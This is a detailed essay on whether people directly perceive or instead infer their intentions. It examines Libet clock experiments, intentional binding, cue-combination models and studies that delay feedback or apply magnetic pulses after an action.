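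Carruthers concludes that the magnet moved the finger and that people wrongly thought they had decided to move it. But Shepherd points out that the experimenters did not publish what people said about their choices, and the magnet only changed the odds. People who responded quickly may already have been close to choosing that finger. He supports this with a study in which people judged which way dots were moving while experimenters jolted their arms. Their reflexes grew stronger as they came closer to deciding, which suggests that the motor system receives information about a decision while the person is still making it.

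Shepherd also rejects Carruthers's claim that an extra belief and desire come between the worker's remark "I'm leaving" and her standing up. He replies that an intention is already a commitment to act, so it needs no further desire to carry it out. He adds that Carruthers took the extra belief and desire from an account of plans for later, which a person has to stick to, and that they do not fit an intention to stand up now.

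Carruthers could give up those particular steps. Vierkant points out that Carruthers needs only the claim that some unconscious deliberation always follows the inner remark, because the remark would then not settle what to do. This seems to happen sometimes, as when a person tells herself "get up now" but turns over and snoozes for another five minutes. But Vierkant thinks such cases are unusual, and they do not show that inner speech never leads directly to action. He thinks the dispute is at a standoff, and that resolving it depends partly on future evidence and partly on whether the unconscious processes would count as deliberation.

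Shepherd has a fallback in case Carruthers is right about the unconscious processes. Suppose someone considers getting off the couch in five seconds and says to herself "sounds good", which raises to 0.9 the chance that she will form the intention. Shepherd suggests that we could still call this a conscious decision, although he admits that doing so would revise the concept. This fallback concedes a good deal to Carruthers, because the person would be directly aware of her assent but would have to infer that she had formed the intention, and one time in ten she would be wrong.

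Whether deciding is something people do is also controversial. In a later paper, *Deciding as Intentional Action* (2014), Shepherd describes the difficulty that before a person decides, she intends only to decide what to do, and that intention cannot guide her to one option over another. Galen Strawson suggests that most decisions are more like reflexes than actions. Shepherd answers that people control their decisions through skilled deliberation and attention. Even if Shepherd is wrong, Carruthers would still need a separate argument that decisions are unconscious, because a person can be conscious of something that merely happens to her.

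### The experience of intending as a product of preparation

Brasil-Neto and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their own experiment. They suggested that the conscious perception of willing an action is "preceded, and possibly generated, by cerebral processes" that a magnet can influence (quoted in Shepherd). In this neuroscientific version of the direct-knowledge view, the brain prepares a movement, the preparation produces an experience of intending, and the person reports that experience.

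If this view is right, people should be able to report an intention before they move. Someone interrupted while her brain is preparing a movement should often say that she was about to move, even though she has no movement to interpret yet, only cues such as inner speech and the feeling of her body getting ready. She should say so more often when the preparation is further along, especially if awareness requires a certain amount of it. People should also sometimes report an intention or urge without moving, because they stopped themselves or because electrical stimulation started the preparation. If the movement and its effects change while the preparation stays the same, the report should not change, unless the later events distort the person's memory.

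However, preparation does not seem to be enough to produce the experience. Triggiani and colleagues describe a study by Keller and Heckhausen in which eight people counted backwards in threes while the experimenters watched for spontaneous movements of the wrist or fingers. A readiness potential preceded even the movements that people were unaware of making, although it was smaller on average than before conscious movements. This smaller potential also lacked a peak over the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, and the researchers suggested that this area might be important for creating intentions. Defenders of the view therefore have to say which part of the preparation produces the experience, or what else the experience requires.

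The experience may also be an urge rather than an intention. In some of Libet's experiments, people prepared to move and then stopped themselves. According to Vierkant, Mele argues that they had been settled on not moving all along, so the urge they felt could not have been an intention to move. Moreover, preparation for a movement could explain only how people know their proximal intentions. The driver may be turning left to visit her mother, but the preparation in her motor areas would be much the same if she were going to the bank.

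### Mistakes about when and mistakes about what

Defenders of direct knowledge have to concede that people are poor at dating their intentions, but this does little to weaken their view. The driver can know that she intends to turn left without knowing to the nearest tenth of a second when she began to intend it. There may not even be an exact time. Triggiani and colleagues note that thoughts and brain processes can last for hundreds of milliseconds, so "the time of the intention" could mean its start, its end or some point in between. People can also misdate a sensation they did feel, as Libet's students did with the pulse on their skin.

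Confident false reports about what a person intended are a harder problem for this view. The man who pressed Button B knew what he had meant to do but did something else, whereas a person who defends a choice that an experimenter has secretly swapped did what she meant to do and then misdescribes it. Anscombe considered two ways a statement such as "I'll do it" can be false. The speaker may be lying, or she may fail to carry out the intention. Neither of these covers an honest mistake about what one chose a minute ago.

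A defender of this view could reply that the person may have known her choice directly when she made it and has since forgotten it. Anscombe's account works best for what a person is doing now, and Teichman sets aside questions about past actions because they also involve memory. But if she had forgotten, we might expect her to say so. If she instead answers fluently and without feeling that she is guessing, her answer must come from something other than the original choice, and she cannot tell the difference. So feeling that we know what we meant is weak evidence that we do.

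Mistakes about reasons seem especially hard for Anscombe to explain, since she defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. But she distinguishes a person's reason for acting from the cause of the action, so she could say that the shopper who praised the quality of her stockings was giving her reason, while the stockings' position on the table was a cause of her choice. This reply works only if quality was the shopper's reason when she chose, and not an explanation she thought of when the experimenter asked.

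### "I'm going to call her"

Suppose a woman hears at dinner that her sister has had a bad week, and says "I'm going to call her." She had not thought about calling until then. She decides in saying it, and the others can now expect her to call.

When someone says she will call, her friends might ask why or when, but it would be odd to ask how she knows. If they ask why, she would give a reason for calling, not evidence that she will. For Anscombe, this distinguishes an expression of intention from an estimate of the future. Paul compares deciding to promising. A promise doesn't exist until someone makes it, and in her view expressing a commitment can likewise be the act of deciding. Other philosophers, whom Gertler calls agentialists in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018), also hold that people commit themselves to attitudes by avowing them.

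Neither read-out nor inference fits this case well. The woman had not yet formed the intention before she spoke, so an experimenter could not have changed it to see whether her words changed. Nor could she have inferred it from the call, which she has not made. Worry about her sister or a wish to look kind might have moved her, and changing either might have changed what she said. But those states would have influenced what she decided, and her words did not report them.

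If sincerely saying that one will do something were enough for intending to do it, the woman could not be wrong about intending to call. Vierkant objects that nobody could then ever be mistaken about having an intention, and that a person could intend to do something without being at all ready to do it. The woman may mean what she says at dinner and still be no more ready to call than the snoozer was to get up. Her words would then have committed her in front of her friends, but she could still be wrong about whether she was settled on calling.

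The case also changes if she had already decided, while driving to dinner, to call. She could then use the same words to report that decision, and they might be a read-out of it. If the next day she says "I was going to call her", she is certainly reporting on the past. Her report may depend on what she decided at dinner, or she may have inferred it from a reminder on her phone and her belief that she is a good sister.

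## The view that reports combine internal signals with later evidence

When the woman at the light switch reports what she meant to do, she may combine any remaining trace of preparing the movement with what she noticed afterwards, such as the click of the switch and the lamp coming on. Frith (2013), in *Action, agency and responsibility*, applies this idea to the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. He thinks the brain builds that feeling from what a person expected before she acted and what happened afterwards.

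The general claim that reports combine internal signals with later evidence is compatible with almost any experimental result. To make it testable, researchers use a theory borrowed from research on the senses to specify how much each source should count.

### Averaging two unreliable sources

Suppose two neighbours saw a friend leave her house. One says the friend left at 8:00, and her guesses are typically out by 10 minutes. The other says 8:30, and hers are typically out by 20. The more reliable neighbour's guess deserves more weight. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess early or late, we get the most precise average by weighting each guess by one over the square of its typical error. The weights are then 1/100 and 1/400, a ratio of four to one, so the best estimate is 8:06. Its typical error is about 9 minutes, slightly less than the more reliable neighbour's 10.

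Psychologists call this cue combination. Ernst and Banks found that people combine sight and touch in this way. Wolpe, Haggard and colleagues tested whether people also do so when they judge the time of an action (*Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding*, 2013).

We can write the same calculation for the time at which a person says she intended to move:

R = w·s + (1 − w)·(f − d)

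Here R is the reported time and s is the time given by the internal preparation signal. Feedback, such as the sight of the hand, places the movement at time f. The person assumes a lag d between intending and moving, so f − d is the time she would infer from the movement alone. The weight w depends on how reliable the two estimates are:

w = σf² / (σs² + σf²)

σs is the typical error of the internal signal, and σf is the typical error of the estimate from feedback, including any uncertainty about the lag. If the feedback is very noisy, w is close to 1 and the report is almost entirely a read-out. If the internal signal is very noisy, w is close to 0, and the person does what the imaginary student in Libet's experiment did when he subtracted a fifth of a second from the time of the movement.

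If an experimenter makes the movement seem to happen later by Δ without changing the internal signal, the report becomes w·s + (1 − w)·(f + Δ − d), which is (1 − w)Δ later than before. The slope, which is the shift in the report divided by the shift in the feedback, is therefore 1 − w. It would be 0 for someone who only read out her intention and 1 for someone who only inferred it from that feedback.

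In an experiment in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, people who saw their hand on video with a delay of 120 ms dated their decision 44 ms later than without the delay. The reported time shifted by 44/120, or 0.37, of the delay, so w, the weight on the internal signal, would be 0.63. Suppose the internal signal places the decision at −200 ms, and the person assumes that her hand moves 200 ms after she decides. Without the delay, she sees it move at 0, so both sources give −200 ms. With the delay, she sees it move at +120 ms, which implies a decision at −80 ms. The weighted average, 0.63 × (−200) + 0.37 × (−80), is about −156 ms, which is 44 ms later than before.

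It is tempting to conclude that the report was 63% read-out. But the video delayed only what people saw. They still felt their hand move at the normal time, and that feeling is later evidence too. If we give it a separate term, the formula becomes

R = ws·s + wv·(v − d) + wp·(p − d)

where v is the time at which sight places the movement, p is the time at which touch and the felt position of the hand place it, and the three weights add up to 1. The video changed only v. It therefore tells us that wv was 0.37 and that the other two weights came to 0.63 between them. The internal signal could account for all of that or none of it. A person with no access to her decision, who trusted the feeling of her hand somewhat more than the sight of it, would also have shifted her report by 44 ms. To find ws, an experimenter would have to delay all the feedback together, or change the internal signal without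 changing the feedback.

Whether the woman meant to press the switch is a yes-or-no question, so combining the evidence means multiplying odds instead of averaging times. Suppose her trace of preparation is four times as likely if she meant to press the switch as if her hand slipped, and the sight of her hand going straight to it is three times as likely. If she starts from even odds and treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, she should put the odds that she meant to at twelve to one. If the trace is faint, it multiplies the odds by a number close to one, and her answer depends almost entirely on what she saw, as Bem would have expected.

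### Intentional binding

In many of the experiments behind the combined view, people report when they moved and when they noticed the result, not what they intended. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) had nine people watch a clock like Libet's and press a key whenever they chose. In some blocks of forty trials nothing followed the press, and in others a tone sounded 250 ms later. People judged the time of the press in some blocks and the time of the tone in others.

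The experimenters also replaced the key press with a twitch of the hand, which they caused by magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex, or with the click of the stimulator over an area where it produced no movement. They then compared the judged time of each event with its judged time when it occurred alone:

| Event before the tone | Shift in that event (ms) | Shift in the tone (ms) |
|---|---|---|
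| Voluntary key press | 15 later | 46 earlier |
| Twitch caused by the magnet | 27 earlier | 31 later |
| Click without movement | 7 earlier | 8 earlier |

The press and its tone seemed 61 ms closer together than when each was judged separately, while the twitch and its tone seemed 58 ms further apart. Haggard and colleagues called the attraction between the press and its tone intentional binding, and proposed that the brain has a specific mechanism for linking intentional actions to their effects.

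A second experiment varied the delay before the tone. When each block had a single delay, twelve students judged the tone 97 ms too early at a delay of 250 ms but only 11 ms too early at 650 ms, compared with tones they had not caused. When the delays were mixed, the shift was 32 ms at the shortest delay and disappeared at the longer ones. If people simply averaged the times of the press and the tone with fixed weights, as if they were one event, the shift would instead grow with the delay, because the two times would be further apart.

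### Expecting the tone and hearing it

The judged time of a key press could shift towards the tone that follows because the person expects the tone as she presses, or because she works out the time of the press after hearing it. In *Awareness of action*, Moore and Haggard (2008) separated these explanations by varying how often the press produced a tone. If the judged time still shifts when no tone sounds, hearing the tone cannot be the cause.

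*Time, action and psychosis* (Moore, Cambridge and colleagues, 2013) describes how to calculate the predictive and retrospective parts of the shift. A tone follows 50% of presses in one block and 75% in another. The predictive part is the shift on silent trials in the 75% block minus the shift on silent trials in the 50% block. The person hears nothing in either case but has more reason to expect a tone in the 75% block. The retrospective part is the shift on trials with a tone minus the shift on silent trials, both within the 50% block. Here the person's expectation is much the same on both kinds of trial, and only the tone differs.

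Moore and Haggard found that both internal signals and later evidence affected when people judged they had pressed a key. When the tone that could follow the press was hard to predict, the judged time shifted only on trials where the tone sounded. When the tone was likely, the judged time shifted even on silent trials, by an amount that depended on what recent presses had produced.

The method nearly makes the two comparisons that distinguish read-out from inference, but it varies people's expectation of a tone. Their intention to press the key was presumably the same in both blocks. The results therefore show that something present before the press affects its judged time, but not that people have access to their intention. People might also use the expectation only after the press. If someone pressed the key and heard nothing, her memory that a tone usually follows could still influence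 when she thought she had pressed it.

Moore and Haggard suggest that awareness switches from prediction to inference as the action occurs, rather than simply averaging the two (quoted in Thilakarathne and Treur, 2015, *Computational cognitive modelling of action awareness*). In their view, predictions come first but don't last, and sensory feedback replaces them because it is more precise and stays in memory. Thilakarathne and Treur built a computer model with both prior and retrospective awareness, and used a single set of parameter values to simulate eight scenarios. They chose the scenarios themselves, so the model shows that one system could produce such patterns, but not that people's reports arise this way.

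*Altered awareness of action in schizophrenia* (Voss, Moore and colleagues, 2010) provides evidence that the two parts are separate. It studied patients with schizophrenia, who sometimes feel that outside forces control their actions. According to Moore and colleagues, these patients lacked the predictive part, yet their overall binding was stronger than other people's. *Delusional thinking and action binding in healthy individuals* concludes that their retrospective part must have been strong. When Moore and colleagues gave twelve healthy volunteers a low dose of ketamine, which produces some symptoms of psychosis, the predictive part instead grew to 24 ms, close to the 27 ms found in people with early signs of psychosis.

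### Do people weight the cues by reliability?

If people combine cues, their estimate of when they made a press should shift less toward a faint tone than toward a loud one. Wolpe and colleagues tested this with twenty volunteers, who heard white noise throughout. The tone was either just loud enough to detect or had two or five times that amplitude. When people judged the timing of tones they had not caused, their answers varied more for the faintest tone (standard deviation 90 ms) than for the loudest (61 ms), so the faint tone was a less reliable cue.

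The judged time of the press shifted 39 ms towards the loudest tone and 32 ms towards the faintest. Cue combination predicts the direction of these shifts, but their size is harder to explain. Judgements of the press alone had a spread of 75 ms. Putting this spread and those for the tones into the formula gives the tone a weight of 0.60 when it is loudest and 0.41 when it is faintest. If people treated the press and the tone as one event, the judged time of the press should have shifted by about 150 ms and 100 ms, roughly three to four times as much as it did.

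The predicted shifts are closer to the measured ones if people expected a lag between the press and the tone. With an expected lag of 185 ms, the predicted shifts are 39 ms and 27 ms. *Re-construction of action awareness depends on an internal model of action-outcome timing* gives some support for such an expectation, because it found that the experienced time of an action depended on the delays people had met on other trials. But I chose 185 ms to fit the first measured shift, and nobody measured the lag these volunteers expected.

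The calculation is also rough because it uses group averages and errors in reading the clock inflate the spreads. It doesn't account for people hearing faint tones late, which should have increased the tones' effect on the judged time of the press.

The shift in the tone's perceived time fits cue combination less well. Cue combination predicts a larger shift for fainter tones, because people should rely more on the press when they can barely hear the tone. The shift did grow from 51 ms to 105 ms as the tone became fainter, but only because people judged fainter tones to be later when they heard them without pressing anything. When they had caused the tone, they gave nearly the same time at every loudness.

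Using two cues should also have made their answers more consistent, as it did with the neighbours. Instead, the spread of answers for the loudest tone rose from 61 ms to 76 ms when a press came before it. The spread for the press fell slightly at two of the three loudness levels, but not significantly.

Wolpe and colleagues conclude that cue combination contributes to the shift in the perceived time of the press but not of the tone. They suggest that the brain activates its representation of an expected tone in advance, so the tone reaches awareness sooner. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* challenges this explanation by noting that the perceived time of an action's effect also shifts when people cannot predict what the effect will be.

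### Intention or only causation

Binding is evidence about intention only if it depends on intention. The comparison with twitches suggests that it does, because the same tone followed both movements. But the twitch differed from the key press in other ways. It took people by surprise, and when each movement occurred alone, people judged the twitch to be 83 ms later than it was, compared with 6 ms for the key press.

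*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* uses that difference to explain the results without appealing to intention. In this model, a person who believes that one event caused another expects a certain interval between them, and her judgements of when both events happened shift to fit it. The separate judgements in the 2002 experiment imply that the press and the tone should seem 259 ms apart, but the twitch and the tone only 182 ms apart, because people notice the twitch late. If people expect about 220 ms, their judgements of the press and its tone shift closer together, while their judgements of the twitch and its tone shift further apart.

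The averages don't fit this explanation exactly. The interval between the press and its tone, originally the longer of the two, ended up at 198 ms, while the interval between the twitch and its tone ended up at 240 ms. Pulling both intervals towards the same value could bring them closer together but could not reverse their order. With only nine participants, though, the reversal may be due to chance. A better test would compare intended presses with accidental ones, provided that people could time both equally well.

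*Beyond the “urge to move”* defends binding as an objective measure of agency, partly because it is sometimes related to how much control people say they had. Binding has the advantage that researchers can measure it without asking people whether they felt in control. For the same reason, it is only indirect evidence about self-reports of intention, since a person could show strong binding and still deny that she had intended anything.

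### Disrupting the preparation of an action

A brain-stimulation experiment connects binding more closely to planning. Moore, Ruge and colleagues (2010), in *Disrupting the experience of control in the human brain*, used magnetic pulses to suppress the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare and start voluntary movements. Ten people then pressed a key that gave them a mild shock on the little finger 250 ms later. Total binding, the sum of the shifts in the perceived times of the press and the shock, was 118 ms, compared with 153 ms after the same pulses over a control area (p = 0.007). After pulses over the area that controls the hand and receives sensations from it, binding was 137 ms, which did not differ significantly from the control.

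The pulses reduced binding while the key and the shock stayed the same, which suggests that binding depends partly on preparation. However, only the shift in the judged time of the shock changed significantly, and the judged time of the press hardly changed. Cue combination explains only the first of these results. If the pulses made people's internal sense of the press noisier, the judged time of the shock should shift less toward the press, as it did. But the judged time of the press should also shift more toward the shock, and it did not.

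The researchers also selected people who already showed binding in both directions, and they did not compare the planning area directly with the hand area. So the experiment doesn't show that planning matters more to binding than carrying out the movement or feeling it.

### What the combined view rules out

If researchers choose the weight after seeing the data, the formula can fit any slope between 0 and 1, but it still rules out some results. Under the formula, delaying the feedback cannot make the reported time of the intention earlier, or move it later by more than the delay. If people weight signals by reliability, blurring the video of the hand should make them rely on it less, so an equally large shift with a blurred video would be evidence against such weighting. If an experimenter could move the internal signal and all the feedback by 100 ms, the report would have to move by 100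 ms too, because the weights add up to 1.

The requirement that the weights add up to 1 is stricter than the claim that a report is partly read out and partly inferred. If shifting the urge by 100 ms moved the reported time by 60 ms, and shifting the evidence of moving by 100 ms moved it by 30 ms, the report would draw on both, but the weights would add up to only 0.9. A defender of the combined view could reply that people also lean towards a habitual answer, such as "just before I moved", but this adds another weight that researchers could adjust to fit the data.

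Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring the reliability of each source first and then predicting the slope. They can do this for sight and touch by testing each sense alone. To do it for intention, they would need people to report when they intended to move without any feedback from moving. They would also need to know the correct time to calculate the error, and Libet knew that only for the skin pulse.

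The average shift could also occur if people never combined internal signals with the video. If they relied entirely on the video on 37% of trials and ignored it on the rest, a delay of 120 ms would still shift their answers by 44 ms on average. But their answers would be more scattered. If the usual spread were 75 ms, the delay would raise it to about 95 ms, whereas a weighted average with constant weights would leave it at 75 ms.

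## Whether events after the action change the reported time of the intention

The experiment with the delayed video of a moving hand comes from *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act* (2009), by William Banks and Eve Isham. They wanted to know whether W depends on when people decide to move or on when they think they moved. Libet's procedure can't separate the two, so Banks and Isham let people move whenever they liked and altered only the feedback about when they had moved.

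### A late beep and a late hand

In the first experiment, people pressed a button at a moment they chose and heard a beep 5 to 60 ms afterwards, which suggested that they had pressed it later than they did. They then reported when they had decided to press. The reported time of the decision got later linearly as the delay increased. At every delay except the shortest, people placed the decision after their muscles had begun the movement.

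A decision that starts a movement cannot come after it, so these reports must have been wrong about the time. Banks and Isham argued that people could not be perceiving a brain event from before the press, because the later beep could not have changed it. In the second experiment, delaying the video had moved the reported decision 44 ms later. They concluded that people largely infer the time of their decision from the apparent time of the response, and that perceiving an earlier brain event "could have, at most, a small influence".

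People's answers shifted when only the later evidence changed, so that evidence contributes to W. But the experiments can't show how little an earlier brain event contributes, because neither of them changed the feeling of the hand moving.

### Repeating the beep experiment

Rigoni, Brass and Sartori (2010), in *Post-action determinants of the reported time of conscious intentions*, repeated the beep experiment while recording brain and muscle activity. They told sixteen students that a beep would sound at the same instant as each button press, but it came 5, 20, 40 or 60 ms late, in random order, with forty trials at each delay. The students could not see their hands, and none reported noticing a mismatch. The researchers excluded one student from the analysis because his or her answers were too erratic.

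On average, the students placed their decision 127 ms before the press at the shortest delay, and 111, 102 and 101 ms before it at the longer delays. The slope of a straight line through these values is 0.46, but the values don't lie close to a line. The first 15 ms of extra delay made the reported time 16 ms later, and the last 20 ms made it only 1 ms later. Rigoni and colleagues speculate that the brain may stop treating a sound as part of the action when it comes too late.

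The students' muscles became active about 99 ms before the press at every delay, so they were not moving later when the beep was late. On average, the students placed the decision before the start of muscle activity at all four delays, although by only 2 or 3 ms at the two longest. The shift in W from the original experiment recurred, but the more surprising finding, that people date their decisions after their muscles have started, did not.

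The brain recordings showed a negative wave 260 to 300 ms after the beep, which grew from 2.9 to 5.1 microvolts as the delay increased. W judgements were later when the wave was larger, and the delay no longer predicted W once the researchers controlled for the size of the wave. They propose that a monitoring system in the brain compares the expected consequences of an action with the actual ones, and that W shifts when the two conflict. But the wave accounted for only a tenth of the variation in W. The analysis also treated four values from each of fifteen students as sixty independent values, so differences between students may have produced some of the relationship.

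A larger study used a much longer delay. Matute, Cubillas and Garaizar (2017), in *Learning to infer the time of our actions and decisions from their consequences*, asked one group of students when they had pressed a key and another group when they had decided to press it. A tone followed either immediately or after 500 ms, in mixed order over eighty trials. Twenty trials without a tone came at the end. After exclusions, 56 students had judged the press and 49 the decision. Their average answers, relative to the actual press, were:

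| Tone | Reported press (ms) | Reported decision (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | −24 |
| Immediate | −11 | −11 |
| 500 ms late | +81 | +28 |

With the late tone, the students reported deciding 28 ms after they had pressed the key. The delay moved the reported decision by 39 ms, which is only 0.08 of the delay, whereas a slope of 0.46 would have moved it by 230 ms. The weight people give a sound therefore depends on when it comes.

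The table also allows a test of a simple version of the inference view, in which people find the time of a decision by subtracting a fixed lag from the apparent time of the press. If they do, the late tone should move both reported times equally. But it moved the reported press by 92 ms, more than twice as far as the reported decision, and the difference between the two shifts was nearly three times its standard error, according to the published statistics. Something therefore kept the reported decision from moving as far as the reported press. It may have been an internal signal of deciding, or the students' general knowledge that people decide before they act, which would make a time long after the press seem wrong.

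In the first ten trials with a late tone, the students placed the decision well after the press, but by the last ten they placed it at about the time of the press. Matute and colleagues suggest that people learn how much time to subtract from when an action's consequences occur. But the answers for immediate tones also moved earlier, and the gap between the two conditions did not shrink reliably, so the students had learned to place their decisions earlier in general rather than to ignore the tone.

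*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) reports an experiment with one participant. A device detected activity in the participant's motor cortex and closed the hand by stimulating its muscles, and a tone followed. When the experimenters switched off the muscle stimulation but kept the tone, the participant dated the intention about 200 ms earlier. Removing the tone but keeping the movement made no reliable difference. For this person, then, the movement seems to have shifted the reported time of the intention towards the time of the movement. The participant could also date an intention when the hand had not moved, although the tone still gave some evidence of when the intention had occurred.

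### Winning and losing

A late beep could affect W simply because people confuse the time of the beep with the time of the press. In *Deceived and Distorted*, Isham, Banks and colleagues (2011) tested whether people also use what they know about an action to work out when it happened. People pressed a key in response to a signal, and each press produced one of two tones. In one experiment the tones meant nothing, and in another they indicated who had won a race. People placed the press closer to the tone in the second experiment. They also placed a press earlier if they believed it had won than if they believed it had lost. The same difference appeared when the experimenters announced the result in words.

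Someone who wins a race has presumably responded quickly, so it makes sense to infer that a winning key press came early. This inference is closer to reasoning than a shift in the reported time towards a sound is. But the people in this experiment judged when they had pressed the key, not when they had intended to, and they pressed it in response to a signal instead of choosing the moment. The results show that people can reconstruct the time of an action from its outcome. They are relevant to W only if people estimate the time of the intention from the time of the action.

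The effect also has limits. In *Rewarding performance feedback alters reported time of action* (2011), people won money for presses described as fast and lost money for those described as slow. They judged the rewarded presses to have come earlier, even though the descriptions could be false. When the experimenters varied the need for speed and the reward separately, neither affected the judged time. If people reasoned from everything they knew, the word "fast" should have been enough. People seem to use such information only when something makes it stand out, as money did here and winning a race may have done in the other study.

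### Magnetic pulses after the action

Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007), in *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, stimulated the brain instead of changing the feedback. People made a simple movement whenever they liked. The experimenters applied a magnetic pulse over the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare voluntary movements, either immediately after the movement or 200 ms after it. The pulse made people report the intention as earlier and the movement as later. The effect was about the same size at both times.

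Three control studies addressed other explanations. The effect was specific to the area stimulated, which counts against distraction by the magnetic pulse's click or its feel on the scalp, since these could distract people from the clock wherever the pulse was aimed. The effect was also specific to modality, which counts against a general disturbance in how people read the clock. Finally, the effect did not occur when the pulse came later, closer to the report, as it should have if the pulse interfered with recalling or stating the answer. Brain activity shortly after the movement therefore seems to help determine the answer.

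Lau and colleagues' result often appears alongside the delayed beep as evidence that people reconstruct their intentions. However, the beep moved the reported press and the reported decision in the same direction, whereas the magnetic pulse moved the reported movement later and the reported intention earlier. If people dated their intentions by subtracting a fixed lag from the time they seemed to move, the pulse would have made both reports later. Subtraction could explain the result only if the pulse also lengthened the lag.

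Lau and colleagues explain their results with a model in which people combine noisy signals to judge when they formed an intention. Disturbing one signal makes people rely more on the others, which can make the reported time earlier or later, depending on the times those other signals indicate. The model can therefore fit shifts in either direction, but experimenters can use it to predict them only if they know those times in advance.

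A beep gives people misleading evidence about when they moved. A pulse gives them no particular evidence about the time, but it disturbs how the brain processes whatever information it has. Even a pure read-out requires that processing, because people have to store the time of the urge and recall it a few seconds later. So the experiment shows that the report depends on brain activity after the action, but not that people inferred it from later evidence.

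### A late experience or a disturbed memory

Lau and colleagues concluded that the perceived onset of an intention depends partly on brain activity after the action. This could be true in two ways. Suppose a woman seems to feel an urge 150 ms before her finger moves. On one account, she felt it then, and the pulse disturbed her memory of when she felt it. On the other, her brain finished producing the experience only over the few hundred milliseconds after she moved, and assigned it a time before the movement.

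Both accounts predict the same reported clock times. The pulse must come soon after the movement to have an effect, but this does not decide between them, because the brain could be completing the experience during that period or storing the time it occurred. Delayed beeps and videos leave the same uncertainty, because they too could change the experience or only the memory of it.

The memory account assumes less. Everyone agrees that people in these experiments must remember where a moving spot was, and that such memories can be wrong. The other account also depends on a claim about when experiences form, and a changed report is only indirect evidence for that claim.

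Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013), in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, favour a version of the first account. They distinguish having a conscious experience, such as deciding to move, from introspecting on it, which means forming a further representation of it. A person introspects when she works out that she decided "just then". They point out that the supplementary motor area is active while people form an intention and again after the movement. They suggest that the later activity helps people judge when the intention occurred, and that the pulse disturbed this judgement rather than the original experience.

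They think the reported clock times are at best imprecise, and that at worst people have no introspective access to their intentions and make up an answer from what they sensed during and after the action. The experiments with beeps and pulses are compatible with both possibilities.

### What the clock adds

The clock's design changes W even when the action and its consequences stay the same. Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness*, had people press a key when they felt like it and report when they felt the urge, using clocks of different designs. The pandemic stopped the study after 26 of the planned 40 participants, and the researchers excluded one. The remaining 25 were all women.

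When the clock hand took 1.28 seconds to go round, people placed the urge closer to the press than when it took the usual 2.56 seconds or a slower 5.12. The difference between the usual speed and the slower one was not significant. People placed the urge earliest on a clock marked only every 30 minutes, and later on one with no marks or with marks every five minutes. Hand length and face size made no significant difference, though a sample this small could have missed a modest effect.

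People who reported an early urge on one of these clocks tended to do so on most of the others. This consistency largely broke down on the fastest clock, which Ivanof and colleagues advise researchers to avoid. The consistency doesn't show that people were detecting their urges, since someone who always subtracted the same lag from the time of the press would also be consistent.

Attention is another source of bias. An event seems to happen earlier when a person attends to it, an effect psychologists call prior entry. Someone concentrating on her urge might therefore date it too early, or too late if she concentrated on the clock instead. Triggiani and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment in which attending to the urge rather than the movement increased activity in the pre-supplementary motor area. Later analysis suggested that people with a larger increase dated the urge earlier.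 If so, asking people to time an intention changes the brain activity they are supposed to be timing.

Paying attention to a decision may also affect the readiness potential, whose onset Libet compared with the reported time of the decision. Guggisberg and Mottaz cite several studies in which the readiness potential started earlier when people had to attend to their decisions. They add that the clock method requires people to pick a single moment as the time they decided, even if their inclination to press built up gradually. When Fahle and colleagues let people show their growing inclination with a joystick, people indicated awareness much earlier than when they had to give one time.

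### People who have not learned to separate the two

Libet's students judged both when they wanted to move (W) and when they moved (M), so they knew the experimenters counted these as separate events. In 2017, Dominik and colleagues tested people without teaching them this distinction. *The Libet Study* (Sanford, Major and King, 2019) reports that those people gave identical times for intending and moving.

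Sanford and colleagues repeated the test with 23 people, who clicked a mouse while watching a clock. In one task they reported when they started the click, and in the other they reported when they intended to click. Two randomly assigned groups did the tasks in opposite orders, and nobody knew during the first task that there would be a second. The difference between the two reported times depended on the order of the tasks, and the researchers concluded that they had replicated the earlier finding. Their report is a student poster, and its statistical test appears to count individual clicks rather than people, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

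The table of answers from Matute and colleagues offers some independent support, although they were not testing this point. Each of their groups answered only one kind of question. With an immediate tone, the group asked about the press and the group asked about the decision both averaged −11 ms. With no tone, the averages were only 16 ms apart, a difference well within chance. In Libet's experiment, W and M were 118 ms apart.

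The gap returned when Dominik and colleagues fully repeated Libet's design, in which people made both judgements. Triggiani and colleagues' figures imply this gap was about 12 ms wider than Libet's.

One explanation is that people have no separate experience of intending whose time they could report. When asked about wanting to move as well as moving, they assume that the wanting came first and choose a slightly earlier time. Libet's gap would then reflect this assumption. Another explanation is that people do feel an urge, but don't take the question "when did you intend to click?" to be about that urge. In ordinary speech, people treat a deliberate click as one event and have little reason to divide it into a fifth of a second of wanting followed by the click.

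Training could also help people notice something they had overlooked. A listener may not pick out the bass line in a song until someone tells her to listen for it. We can't tell from the experiments on untrained people whether instructions direct attention to an urge that was already there or lead people to invent one. But the experiments do show that we can't assume people report the interval between W and M spontaneously.

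### What the biases do to each argument

Libet's argument depends on W being accurate enough to compare with the start of the readiness potential. It is unwise to treat −200 ms as the moment of awareness, because W varies with instructions, practice and clock design. But inaccuracy alone does not show that the urge came first. In the full repetition of his design, people placed the urge later than Libet's students had, which would put it even further behind the start of the readiness potential. Biases could close the gap of about 350 ms only if they were large and made people report their urges too late.

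The same problems weaken the argument from shifted W judgements. The number of marks on a clock changes when people say they decided, yet nobody would say that they work out the time of their decision from the number of marks. So a shift in W does not by itself show that people inferred the time of their intention. The shifts are also small relative to the clock's scale. On the clock Rigoni and colleagues used, neighbouring positions were 45 ms apart, and the largest average shift was 26 ms.

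Still, Banks and Isham compared answers on the same clock and changed only the feedback. A bias that makes everyone's answers 50 ms too late would not change the difference between the conditions. The clock's faults are therefore a good reason to doubt that people placed their decisions after their muscles had started, which depends on the absolute times, but a weaker reason to doubt that late feedback made the reported time later.

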